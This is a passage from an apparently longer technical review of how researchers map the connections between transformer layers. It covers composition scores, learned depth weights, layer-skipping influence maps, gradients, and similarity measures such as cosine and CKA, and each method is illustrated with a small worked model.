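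So the weights hold traces of real connections, but the method succeeded only in part. Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit they already knew, which makes it easier to recognise a good score. They found clean signals for query and value composition but not for key composition, the type behind the induction head.

A strong link can also be real but irrelevant to the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads in GPT-2 small by how strongly they compose with a given later head. For the name movers, an inhibition head appeared every time, at a median rank of 4. But when the ranking included the first layer, two duplicate-token heads took the top ranks nearly everywhere. They also did so on counterfactual prompts, because they write at every position, so their high rank was not evidence of a role in this task. A diagram of composition scores is best used as a list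 of connections to test.

### Models that learn their connections

Models with depth weights contain a table of which earlier layers feed which later ones, and a plot of this table shows numbers the model actually uses.

DenseFormer's fixed grid is exact, but it is easy to misread because the design averages whole states instead of separate contributions. Suppose layer 3 of the worked model received 0.2 of the starting state, 0.3 of the state after layer 1 and 0.5 of the state after layer 2. The starting state is part of all three, so its total weight is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1. Layer 1's contribution is part of the last two, so its total weight is 0.8, and layer 2's is 0.5. The grid's brightest cell would be at the latest state, although the starting state has the largest total weight. *Attention Residuals* and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both print DenseFormer's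 rule as if it weighted separate contributions.

DenseFormer's weights did not help in the Kimi Team's comparison. A 16-layer model reached a loss of 1.767 with them and 1.766 without, while Attention Residuals reached 1.737. The Kimi Team takes this as a sign that depth weights should depend on the input. In the same table, however, a version of Attention Residuals with fixed weights reached 1.749, which is more than half of the improvement. Weighting separate outputs instead of whole states may therefore matter about as much as adapting to the input.

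In Attention Residuals, a softmax sets the weights. Let v₀ be the embedding, vᵢ the output of sublayer i, and wₗ the learned vector of the receiving sublayer l. Then

αᵢ→ₗ = exp(wₗ · Norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wₗ · Norm(vⱼ))

with the sum running over all sources from 0 to l − 1. Normalisation applies only here, so that a source does not get a large weight just for being long. When the model then adds up the weighted sources, each vector enters at its full size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* adds a learned scale to the normalisation and notes that this can bring differences in length back into the weights.

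Training starts with every wₗ at zero, which makes all the weights in a row equal. This equal share is the natural baseline for reading the grid after training. A weight of 0.2 is six times the equal share in a row with 30 sources, but below it in a row with four. A shared colour scale hides this difference, and lower rows look paler because they divide the same total among more cells.

Later designs make the table harder to draw. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) runs several independent softmaxes over depth, so each sublayer has several rows. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) uses two streams and, according to Qin and colleagues, weighs the sources in one stream with scores computed from the other. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of sources with a fixed-size matrix, which leaves no explicit weights to plot. In the simplest version,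 the weights can be recovered with some algebra, but they may be negative and need not add up to 1. Qin and colleagues similarly multiply out the steps between two sublayers to get one effective coefficient for the widened residual paths in DeepSeek V4.

Adding depth weights to an ordinary model may not show how its layers were originally connected. *DenseFormer* tried adding them during fine-tuning and found that the model had already settled into a solution that did not use them. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) successfully converted an ordinary model by fine-tuning, with weights that add to the usual sum instead of replacing it. However, the resulting map describes the converted model and not necessarily the original.

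### Reading the map of a 10-billion-parameter model

Qin and colleagues publish depth-weight heat maps for a model with 15 layers, or 30 sublayers. The sources are the embedding, numbered 0, and eight blocks of up to four sublayers each. If a block is incomplete, its sum so far serves as the source. The model retrieves from these sources in four parallel streams. The first uses each source unchanged, while the other three blend it with the same source at preceding tokens, over windows of 4, 8 and 12 positions.

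This gives eight panels, one for the attention sublayers and one for the MLP sublayers in each stream. Each row of a panel is a receiving layer, and each column is a source. Colour shows the average weight over the tokens of several passages, and hatching marks sources that do not exist yet.

The clearest patterns are a band near the diagonal, which means layers draw mostly on the current block or the one just completed, and vertical bands, which mean many layers draw on the same source. In the MLP panels, streams 2 and 3 have a visible band at the embedding, while streams 1 and 4 give it little weight. Qin and colleagues also report strong vertical bands at block 6 in streams 2 and 4, and at block 7 in stream 3.

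The bands at blocks 6 and 7 are weaker evidence of long-range connections than the band at the embedding, which is the only one of the three that reaches across most of the model. A full block covers two layers, so block 6 consists of layers 11 and 12. Its column can have at most five rows, from layer 11 to layer 15, and block 6 is either the current block or the latest completed one in all of them except layer 15. Block 7 starts at layer 13, so its whole column lies near the diagonal. The bands at blocks 6 and 7 may still show a real preference for one nearby block over another.

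The attention panels show weight spread across more sources than the MLP panels, with a good deal of it on the embedding and early blocks. The block structure could explain part of this difference. When an MLP sublayer runs, its current block always contains at least the output of the attention sublayer just before it. In every second layer, the attention sublayer opens a new block and has no current block to read, so its weight has to go to earlier sources. But the Kimi Team found the same difference in a 16-layer model without blocks, where every sublayer output is a separate source, so blocks cannot be the whole explanation. The team suggests that attention routes information across layers while MLPs work more locally.

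The four panels in a row are not directly comparable either, because they leave out the coefficients the model later uses to combine the streams. Those coefficients also depend on the input, and a bright cell contributes little if its stream has a small one.

### What a bright cell supplies

A depth weight is a multiplier, so its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 contributes more than a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 (length 2 versus 0.8), although its cell is much paler. The Kimi Team notes that block vectors can differ greatly in length because each is a sum of several outputs, and found that output lengths rise within each block and drop at its boundary. Plotting weight times length would correct for these differences.

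Direction matters as well, as the worked model shows. Give it depth weights before layer 3, with 0.5 on the embedding (1, 0), 0.2 on layer 1's contribution (0, 2) and 0.3 on layer 2's contribution (2, 0). The input to layer 3 is then

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (1.1, 0.4)

Layer 3 reads only the second coordinate, so it adds (0, −0.2). All of that comes from layer 1, even though layer 1 has the smallest depth weight of the sources. Seeing which layers are connected in a model with depth weights therefore requires both the depth-weight grid, which shows how much of each source arrives, and the composition score, which shows whether the layer can read it.

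Averaging over tokens also hides whether a sublayer switches between sources or mixes them. If a sublayer takes everything from block 2 for half of the tokens and everything from block 5 for the other half, its average weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A sublayer that always mixes the two equally has the same averages, so the two rows look identical. A second grid showing the spread across tokens would distinguish them, as would separate maps for different kinds of token.

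The choice of sources also changes how sharp a map looks. Luo and colleagues tracked the largest weight in each row of a 28-layer model. This weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers when the sources were whole states, but stayed at about 0.6 when they were the changes between states. They describe the first result as nearly uniform, which seems too strong, since an equal share among 28 sources is less than 0.04. They also present it as a flaw of Attention Residuals, but they tested their own reconstruction, and the Kimi Team's formula applies weights to separate outputs, not whole states.

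The 0.6 also understates the source's total coefficient, because Luo and colleagues' design adds the weighted sources to the ordinary sum. A source with a weight of 0.6 therefore has a total coefficient of 1.6, and one with a weight of 0.01 has 1.01. The first looks sixty times as strong as the second on the heat map, but the real ratio is about 1.6.

Distant sources can matter even when their cells are pale. The diagonal dominates the Kimi Team's maps, but a version trained to use only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs kept almost none of the full-access model's improvement over an ordinary transformer. Its loss was 1.764, compared with 1.737 for full access and 1.766 for the ordinary transformer. Because these models were trained separately, the comparison doesn't show which layer of a finished model relies on which source. Finding that out requires removing a layer's contribution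 and measuring how the later layers change.

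## Which later layers change when one layer is skipped?

An influence map shows how the output of every later layer changes when each layer of a trained model is skipped in turn. Csordás and colleagues made these maps for several open models, along with plots of what each layer adds. They concluded that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the next-token prediction and produces little that later computation uses, and that models do not solve problems step by step from layer to layer. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, and other researchers have challenged it.

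### Making an influence map

Csordás and colleagues run the model on a prompt and record the contribution of every layer at every token position. They then skip layer s, let the later layers react, and compare each one's new contribution with its old one:

influence of s on l = ‖cₗ − c′ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

Here cₗ is the contribution of layer l in the ordinary run, and c′ₗ is its contribution in the run without layer s. Each position in each prompt gives a ratio, and the map shows the largest one for each pair of layers. The main map is for Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The model has 80 layers, so there are 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. The colour scale runs from 0 to 1, and any ratio above 1 gets the same colour as 1.

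A ratio of 0 means that the later layer adds exactly what it added before the skip. A ratio of 1 can mean that the layer's contribution vanished, doubled, or kept its length but turned by 60 degrees. A layer that adds almost nothing can also have a bright cell, because the formula compares the change only with that layer's own small contribution.

Because each cell shows the largest ratio across all positions in the ten prompts, a single unusual token can make it bright. A dark cell is more informative, since it means that no position showed a large change. For example, when Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the new map, made from 20 examples, seemed to show much more influence from the later layers. In individual examples, however, the effect was mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

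In the worked model, the calculation looks like this.

| Skipped layer | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Influence on layer 2 | Influence on layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | | |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | | (0, −1) | | 0 |

These values match the composition scores, but only for this input. If the start state is (0, 1), layer 1 adds nothing, so both of its influences fall to 0.

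### Direct influence and chains of reactions

Suppose layer 3 of the worked model instead added (0, −0.5 × first coordinate), so that it read the coordinate that layer 2 writes to and not the one that layer 1 writes to. In the ordinary run it would add (0, −1.5). When layer 1 is skipped, layer 2 has nothing to read and adds nothing, so the first coordinate stays at 1 and layer 3 adds only (0, −0.5). The change has length 1 and the original contribution has length 1.5, so the influence of layer 1 on layer 3 is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, all of it through layer 2.

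A local map leaves out such chains. To make one, researchers take the recorded state that entered layer l, subtract layer s's contribution and run only layer l on the result. Here, subtracting (0, 2) from (3, 2) leaves (3, 0), and layer 3 still adds (0, −1.5).

| Pair of layers | Influence when the change propagates | Local influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

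The ordinary map therefore shows total effects, and the local map shows direct effects. A reader can use both maps to recover the chain from layer 1 through layer 2 to layer 3.

A direct effect can also be missing from the ordinary map. If layer 3 added (0, 0.5 × (second coordinate − first coordinate)), it would add (0, −0.5) with or without layer 1, because removing layer 1 lowers both coordinates by 2 (the second directly, the first through layer 2) and leaves their difference unchanged. The ordinary map would show 0, although the local ratio would be 2, drawn as 1.

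In the local maps that Csordás and colleagues drew for Llama and Qwen models, effects on later tokens appear as a few scattered bright spots, often between distant layers. They interpret these spots as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. The map of Qwen 3 32B shows one unusual layer that draws on many earlier layers and carries most of their information to later tokens.

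Both kinds of map also have a version that covers only future tokens. Csordás and colleagues pick a position in the text, skip layer s for tokens up to that position, and measure changes in later layers only for the tokens after it. Those later tokens still have their own contribution from layer s, so any change in them must have come from earlier tokens through attention. This version shows whether the model reuses what a layer computed for earlier text, but not whether one layer builds on another at the same position. For the worked model, which has only one token, the future-token map would be blank even though layer 1 influences both other layers.

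### A strong first half and a weak second half

Csordás and colleagues also plot two simpler quantities, the relative norm and the cosine, against depth. The relative norm is the length of a layer's contribution divided by the length of the incoming state. The cosine compares the directions of the two. It is near 0 when the layer adds something in a new direction, positive when the layer strengthens what is already in the state, and negative when the layer counteracts it. The worked model has one layer of each kind.

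| Layer | State received | Contribution | Relative norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.28 | −0.55 |

Neither quantity measures influence. Layer 2 has a relative norm of 0.89 but no influence on layer 3.

In the Llama models, the relative norm drops sharply near the middle of the stack and stays low until the last few layers. The cosine changes at a similar depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes the same change in Qwen 2.5 models, where the cosine is mostly negative in the first half and then turns positive. The paper interprets negative values as layers erasing features and positive values as layers refining them. That may be too specific, because the cosine compares a contribution with the whole state, not with any particular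 feature in it.

The influence map of Llama 3.1 70B divides in the same place. Skipping a layer in the first half affects later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. Csordás and colleagues find that skipping a late layer at every position still changes the predicted probabilities substantially, but skipping it only at earlier positions barely changes later predictions. The late layers therefore seem to work mainly on the next token.

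The influence map is only partly independent confirmation of the norm plot. If a layer adds a vector 3% as long as the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by only about 3%. The next layer's output will usually change little too, unless that layer is very sensitive to the direction of the change. Some of the darkness in the second half is therefore expected, given the small relative norms.

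The pattern is common but not universal. Hu and colleagues found it in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. In Qwen 3, the relative norms of the later layers drop less. Qwen 3 32B is unusual in that its early layers seem to make little use of each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

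The pattern also depends on how the model was trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares a conventionally trained model of 1.7 billion parameters with models grown to the same 24 layers. The grown models started shallow, and the researchers repeatedly inserted copies of layers from the middle, four at a time, and continued training. In a grown model's influence map, the later layers have more influence than in the conventional model. The map also has a repeating pattern, in which skipping the second layer of a middle block strongly affects the third. In the local map, the third layer of each middle block depends directly on almost all earlier layers.

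The grown models predicted unseen text about as well as the conventional one and did better on maths word problems, scoring 16.1% and 18.6% against 13.8%. Stacking transformer layers therefore does not have to produce a weak second half. However, the comparison does not show that the stronger late layers caused the better scores, because growing a model changes more than its influence map.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

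To answer some questions, a model must look up one fact before it can look up another. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to find 86 before it can find radon. Researchers call each lookup a hop. If a model answers without writing out its reasoning, it might find the intermediate result in one layer and use it in a later one. Questions with more hops should then involve deeper layers.

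Csordás and colleagues used a method called residual erasure to test whether Llama 3.1 70B solves a sum step by step through its layers. They replace one token's state at one layer with an average state, let the model continue, and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep into the model the information at that token still affects the answer. Erasing a token's state in the second half of the layers had little effect, and the later steps of the sum used no more depth than the earlier ones. If the model solved the sum step by step, the numbers for the later steps should have affected the answer until deeper layers.

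They also condensed the influence map into a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by influence:

depth score = Σ (s × eₛ) / Σ eₛ

where eₛ is the average influence of layer s on all later layers, measured on future tokens. In the original worked model, e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0, so the score is 1. In the version with the changed layer 3, e₁ is 0.83 and e₂ is 0.67, and the score rises to 1.44. Csordás and colleagues computed it for 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. They also computed a version based on changes in the output. The scores did not rise with difficulty.

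The depth score is an average position, so it doesn't measure how many layers a problem relies on. Suppose an easy problem relies equally on layers 30 to 50 and a hard one on layers 20 to 60. The hard problem uses about twice as many layers, but both have a score of 40.

This possibility matters because Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found such a widening. They used short family stories that required the model to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to give a single-token answer. They changed one relationship in each story, then ran the changed version while copying in the original state at one layer and one position. This is called patching. If patching the changed word restores the original answer, the later tokens have not yet received the information or can still get it from that position. If patching the final token restores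 the answer, the information has already reached that token. In the layers between these two stages, the model is moving information across tokens.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, longer stories made this movement of information start earlier and finish later. The results for ordinary pretrained models were weaker. Information generally left the changed word earlier in longer stories, and some larger models reached a plausible answer several layers sooner for short stories. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did the task badly, so they are a poor test of how a model solves it.

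Hu and colleagues found no adaptation to difficulty when they compared everyday reasoning questions (HellaSwag), GSM8K and a harder maths contest (AIME24). Curth and colleagues suspect that this comparison defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a factual answer has several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needs more layers than the rest. Averaging is therefore a plausible problem, because it mixes the hard token with easier ones.

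The measurements of Hu and colleagues are also less stable than their conclusion suggests. They define "effective depth" as the point where a model stops computing and starts refining, and locate it in three ways. In Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM8K, the cosine measure puts this point 73% of the way through the layers, while two comparisons with the final prediction put it at 91% and 94%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one of these measures puts it at layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME24. In all three 14-billion-parameter models, the cosine measure puts it three to five layers deeper for GSM8K than for HellaSwag, but no deeper for AIME24 than for GSM8K. That pattern could reflect the type of text rather than its difficulty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

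A model that cannot chain facts without writing out the steps will not use more of its depth on questions with more hops. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models stayed near random guessing on two-hop questions about birth years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Stronger models can chain facts some of the time. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. The influence maps are of Llama and Qwen, so they cannot show how Gemini did this.

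Transformers can learn to use depth for multi-step reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model had little such effect.

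Other work has looked for the intermediate results themselves. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which early layers identify the intermediate answer and later layers use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found a different order when it decoded the names of people and things from the states of a Llama 3 model, using questions the model answered correctly. In four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the last token from about layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate result was readable only from about layer 19. This is hard to reconcile with the model working through the hops in order at that token, although a model may use information before researchers can decode it.

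The influence maps therefore suggest that later tokens in most conventionally trained open models make little use of what the second half of the layers computed for earlier tokens. They do not show that language models fail to compose results in depth, because composition could still happen in the first half of the layers, or at the final token, which the future-token map does not cover. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) reports that training makes neighbouring layers produce results together that they do not produce separately, which contradicts the view that each layer makes a small, independent refinement. But it also relies on removing layers, which puts the rest of the model in states it would not normally be in, and it measures little of the coordination between distant layers.

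The test material also matters. Ten maths problems are a small sample, and Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that claims that deep layers are unimportant usually come from narrow evaluations.

### Does a deeper model do anything new?

Csordás and colleagues approached the same issue by comparing a small model with a large one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's state on the same text. They then drew the prediction error as a grid:

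error = ‖large model's state − predicted state‖ / ‖large model's state‖

The lowest errors lie along the diagonal, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicts a layer halfway up the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation.

The diagonal shows that the two models go through similar stages in a similar order, but it is weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new. A new result that makes up a small share of a state's length would barely raise the error, however important it is for the answer. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. In a regression on 132 models from a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher even after accounting for width, so depth clearly helps in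 some way.

### The same maps for protein models

Protein language models apply the transformer design to chains of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents influence maps for 26 of these models from seven families. They are a useful test because many of them fill in masked positions using the sequence on both sides, or learn to repair corrupted sequences step by step, instead of predicting the next token.

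Such models have no future tokens, so Siji and colleagues skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others. They masked 15% of each sequence, skipped the layer at a random 20–80% of the masked positions and 20–80% of the unmasked ones, and measured the effect at the remaining masked positions. They kept the largest result from 40 protein sequences, with four random selections for each. This intervention is milder than the original, which skips the layer for every earlier token. Here, the measured positions can still draw on many tokens that kept the layer, which could make some cells darker.

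Most of the maps again show little influence from the late layers. In the ESM2 family, the pattern is faint at 35 million parameters, clear from 150 million and strongest at 15 billion. The models that do not read from left to right have a second region of low influence among the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these early layers develop features within each position, and that the model later combines those features across positions.

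ProGen3 and ESM3 differ from the other families. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, the weak late region does not become more pronounced in larger models. In ESM3, which can take in a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, the weakest influence is in the first half. Over roughly the first 60% of ESM3's layers, the states it computes from the sequence alone resemble those it computes from the structure alone, but they diverge in later layers. Siji and colleagues think the early layers may mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. This explanation fits, but the evidence comes from one model, because only the smallest ESM3 is public. DPLM2, which also handles both kinds of input, does not show the same shift.

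The replication extends the basic pattern well beyond text, but it does not settle the argument about composition, because a protein sequence has no obvious counterpart to a two-hop question. The colours may also not be directly comparable with those for Llama. Siji and colleagues describe their measure as a change in later representations. If these are whole states rather than each layer's contribution, a change made by one layer carries over into every state above it, and the cells for later layers can stay bright even if those layers do not react.

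### Gradients as a cheaper substitute

Skipping each layer in turn takes a lot of computation. The layers below the skipped one do not change, but the model has to rerun every layer above it. For an 80-layer model, this takes as much computation as about 40 full runs per prompt. A map that separates positions as well as layers takes far more, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 80,000 states to remove one at a time.

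A gradient avoids most of these runs. It measures how fast one number in the model changes when another changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient of one chosen number with respect to every earlier state. A heat map can show these gradients with tokens on the horizontal axis and layers on the vertical. If the chosen number comes from a state in the middle of the map, only states in lower layers at the same or earlier positions can affect it, and these form a rectangle below and to the left. The states that the middle state can affect form another rectangle above and to the right, but each of them needs its own backward pass. A layer-by-layer grid also needs a pass for every later layer, so gradients avoid few runs there.

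Because the worked model is linear, gradients give exactly the same results as skipping. If M₂ and M₃ are the matrices of layers 2 and 3, and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the effect of layer 1's contribution c₁ on layer 3 is

- total effect: M₃(I + M₂)c₁
- direct effect: M₃c₁

With the changed version of layer 3, the total effect is (0, −1) and the direct effect is (0, 0). Dividing the lengths of these effects by layer 3's original length of 1.5 gives 0.67 and 0, as before.

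Real layers are not linear, so a gradient can badly mispredict the effect of a change as large as removing a layer's whole contribution. Suppose layer 2 added the second coordinate to the first, but never more than 1. After layer 1, the second coordinate is 2, which is over the limit, so changing it slightly doesn't affect what layer 2 adds and the gradient is 0. Skipping layer 1 lowers the coordinate from 2 to 0, and layer 2 then adds 0 instead of 1. The gradient map would show no influence where the skipping map would show an influence of 1.

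The method used to reduce vectors to single numbers can also hide effects. Many gradient maps would use the length of a later state as that number, but a state can change direction without changing length. Summing the entries of the resulting gradient is also risky, because positive and negative entries cancel.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem of large changes by averaging the gradient over many small steps between a baseline and the actual value. In the example with the limit, the gradient is 1 while the second coordinate rises from 0 to 1, and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the full change of 2 gives 1, the correct answer. Csordás and colleagues applied both integrated gradients and residual erasure to Llama 3.1 70B, and found little effect from the second half of the layers with either method. Integrated gradients require a separate backward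 pass for each step.

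## What does a similarity map of the layers show?

A similarity map shows where the model's state changes from layer to layer and where it stays much the same. To make one, researchers run the model as usual, without skipping layers or computing gradients, and record the state after each layer. They then compare every pair of states and colour a grid, with the layers along both axes, by how similar each pair is.

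### Comparing directions

The simplest measure is the cosine between two states. The worked model passes through (1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), which gives this grid:

| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| After layer 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| After layer 2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.96 |
| After layer 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1 |

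Similarity doesn't have to fall as layers get further apart. The final state is more similar to the starting state than to the state after layer 1, because layer 2 lengthens the first coordinate and layer 3 removes half of what layer 1 added.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself, as a fraction of a half-turn:

angular distance = arccos(cosine) / π

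A distance of 0 means two states point in the same direction, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The worked model's states after layers 2 and 3 are about 15° apart, a distance of 0.085. *CURing Large Models* (2025) reports a similar distance, 0.0868, between layers 24 and 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gromov and colleagues compare states only at the last token of each text, because only that token's state depends on the whole text, and average over 10,000 texts.

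### Comparing arrangements

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange a set of examples. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Let X and Y hold the states at two layers, with one row per example, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when examples that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. In the following example, Y is X rotated by 90 degrees, while Z keeps every direction in X but changes the lengths.

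| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Example 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Example 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Example 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Cosine with X, every example | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CKA with X | 1 | 68/68 = 1 | 32/68 ≈ 0.47 |

The rotation takes every cosine to 0 but leaves CKA at 1, while the change of lengths leaves every cosine at 1 but more than halves CKA. One map can therefore show high similarity where the other shows low similarity, which is a good reason to draw both. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) does this for models for tabular data.

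Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation because two separately trained networks may encode the same information along different axes. Ignoring rotation is harder to justify within a single transformer, because all its layers share one residual stream and later layers read fixed directions of it. Rotating the worked model's final state (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which changes the prediction from A to B, but CKA would still give a perfect similarity score.

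### Bright blocks and dark borders

Most similarity maps have bright squares along the diagonal, separated by darker lines. A bright square means the state changes little over a run of layers. Researchers often interpret each square as a phase of processing, and the dark line between two squares as the point where one phase ends and the next begins. Fu and colleagues divide their CKA maps into early, middle and late phases and take this as confirmation that the phases perform fundamentally different operations.

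Some borders between blocks are very sharp. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) examined a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, dropped to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and stayed close to 1 between neighbouring layers after that. The map shows that the state clearly changes at layer 6, but not what the change is. Naming the phase that a block represents requires other evidence.

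Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, drew CKA maps for thirteen models and counted the pairs of layers that scored at least 0.8. They found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many such pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones, and concluded that similarity is not local. The ratio mostly reflects how many non-adjacent pairs there are. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs (96%) passed the threshold, compared with 125 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs (36%), so adjacent layers are still far more likely to be similar. More interestingly, the first three layers of this model resembled some of the last ones more than they resembled the middle ones.

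### Drawing a state's path

A trajectory plot shows each layer's state as a point on a plane and joins the points in layer order. The worked model needs no projection because its states already have two coordinates. Its path goes up, right and then partway down. The states of a real model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a projection must reduce them to two.

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) shows a token's path through the layers of GPT-2. A user clicks a generated word, then picks one of the earlier tokens to see its path. Labels can show which vocabulary tokens have embeddings closest to each state. Singh and Mueller observe gradual change in the early layers, more drift from the middle on, and a sharp turn or inward collapse at the end.

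The projection method is t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours close, even if that distorts larger distances. The length of a segment, the angle of a turn and the gap between two paths are therefore unreliable, and Singh and Mueller advise interpreting them only qualitatively. Principal component analysis is more predictable because it keeps the two directions with the most variation, but it discards all the others, even if the output depends heavily on them. For example, keeping only the first coordinate of the worked model would give the path 1, 1, 3, 3, and layers 1 and 3 would seem to do nothing.

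The system's compare mode draws the path of the same earlier token twice, once for each of two generated words, and the paths sometimes diverge. The divergence probably comes from the projection rather than the model. In GPT-2, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if the text up to that token is the same, its two paths should coincide. Singh and Mueller attribute the divergence to the model recomputing earlier states as the text grows.

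Semantic Pathway also reduces clutter by leaving out layers where the state changes little. Like many interpretations of similarity maps, this assumes that small changes are unimportant.

### Similar states, different answers

Layer 3 of the worked model supplies half of A's final lead over B, raising it from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 1 = 2, yet the states after layers 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.96. CKA is even less sensitive to this change, at 0.999 between the two layers when the model is run from the start states (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives.

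High similarity between neighbours is largely a consequence of the residual stream, which carries the old state forward and adds to it. If a contribution is at right angles to the state and r times as long, then

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

When a layer adds a vector that is orthogonal to the state and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer is 0.995. Whether the added vector matters depends on which directions the later layers and the unembedding read, which the cosine doesn't measure.

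Siji and colleagues found that the layers with little influence in their protein models also had similar states. Small contributions can produce both patterns, so the two results are only partly independent evidence.

Gromov and colleagues used similarity to choose which layers to remove. They look for the block of n layers whose input and output have the smallest angular distance, delete it, and then fine-tune the model briefly to repair the damage. Their heat map shows the block's first layer on the horizontal axis and its size on the vertical. They rescale each row separately to run from 0 to 1, so a cell coloured as "most similar" has the smallest distance in its row, but that distance may still be large. In most models the deep layers were the most alike, except for the last one, which changed the state a great deal.

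After the repair, Llama-2-70B kept most of its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU until 40–50% of its layers were removed. However, its accuracy on the maths problems of GSM8K fell with any amount of removal, so layers that look redundant on the map were still useful for some tasks. Removing the deepest layers apart from the last, without using the map, worked almost as well after fine-tuning, though much worse before it. *CURing Large Models*, which compresses layers instead of deleting them, also found that choosing layers by angular distance was only slightly better than taking the last ones. Angular distance is still used, for example in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026).

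Usama and Jung group similar layers, keep one from each group and fine-tune the result. When they halved LLaMA-3.1-8B this way, its perplexity depended heavily on which layers they kept. The full model had a perplexity of 6.4, where lower values mean better prediction. Keeping the layer in each group that changes its input most gave 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 450. If the layers in a group were "functionally equivalent", as Usama and Jung describe them, the choice should have made little difference.

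### When a few numbers fill the whole map

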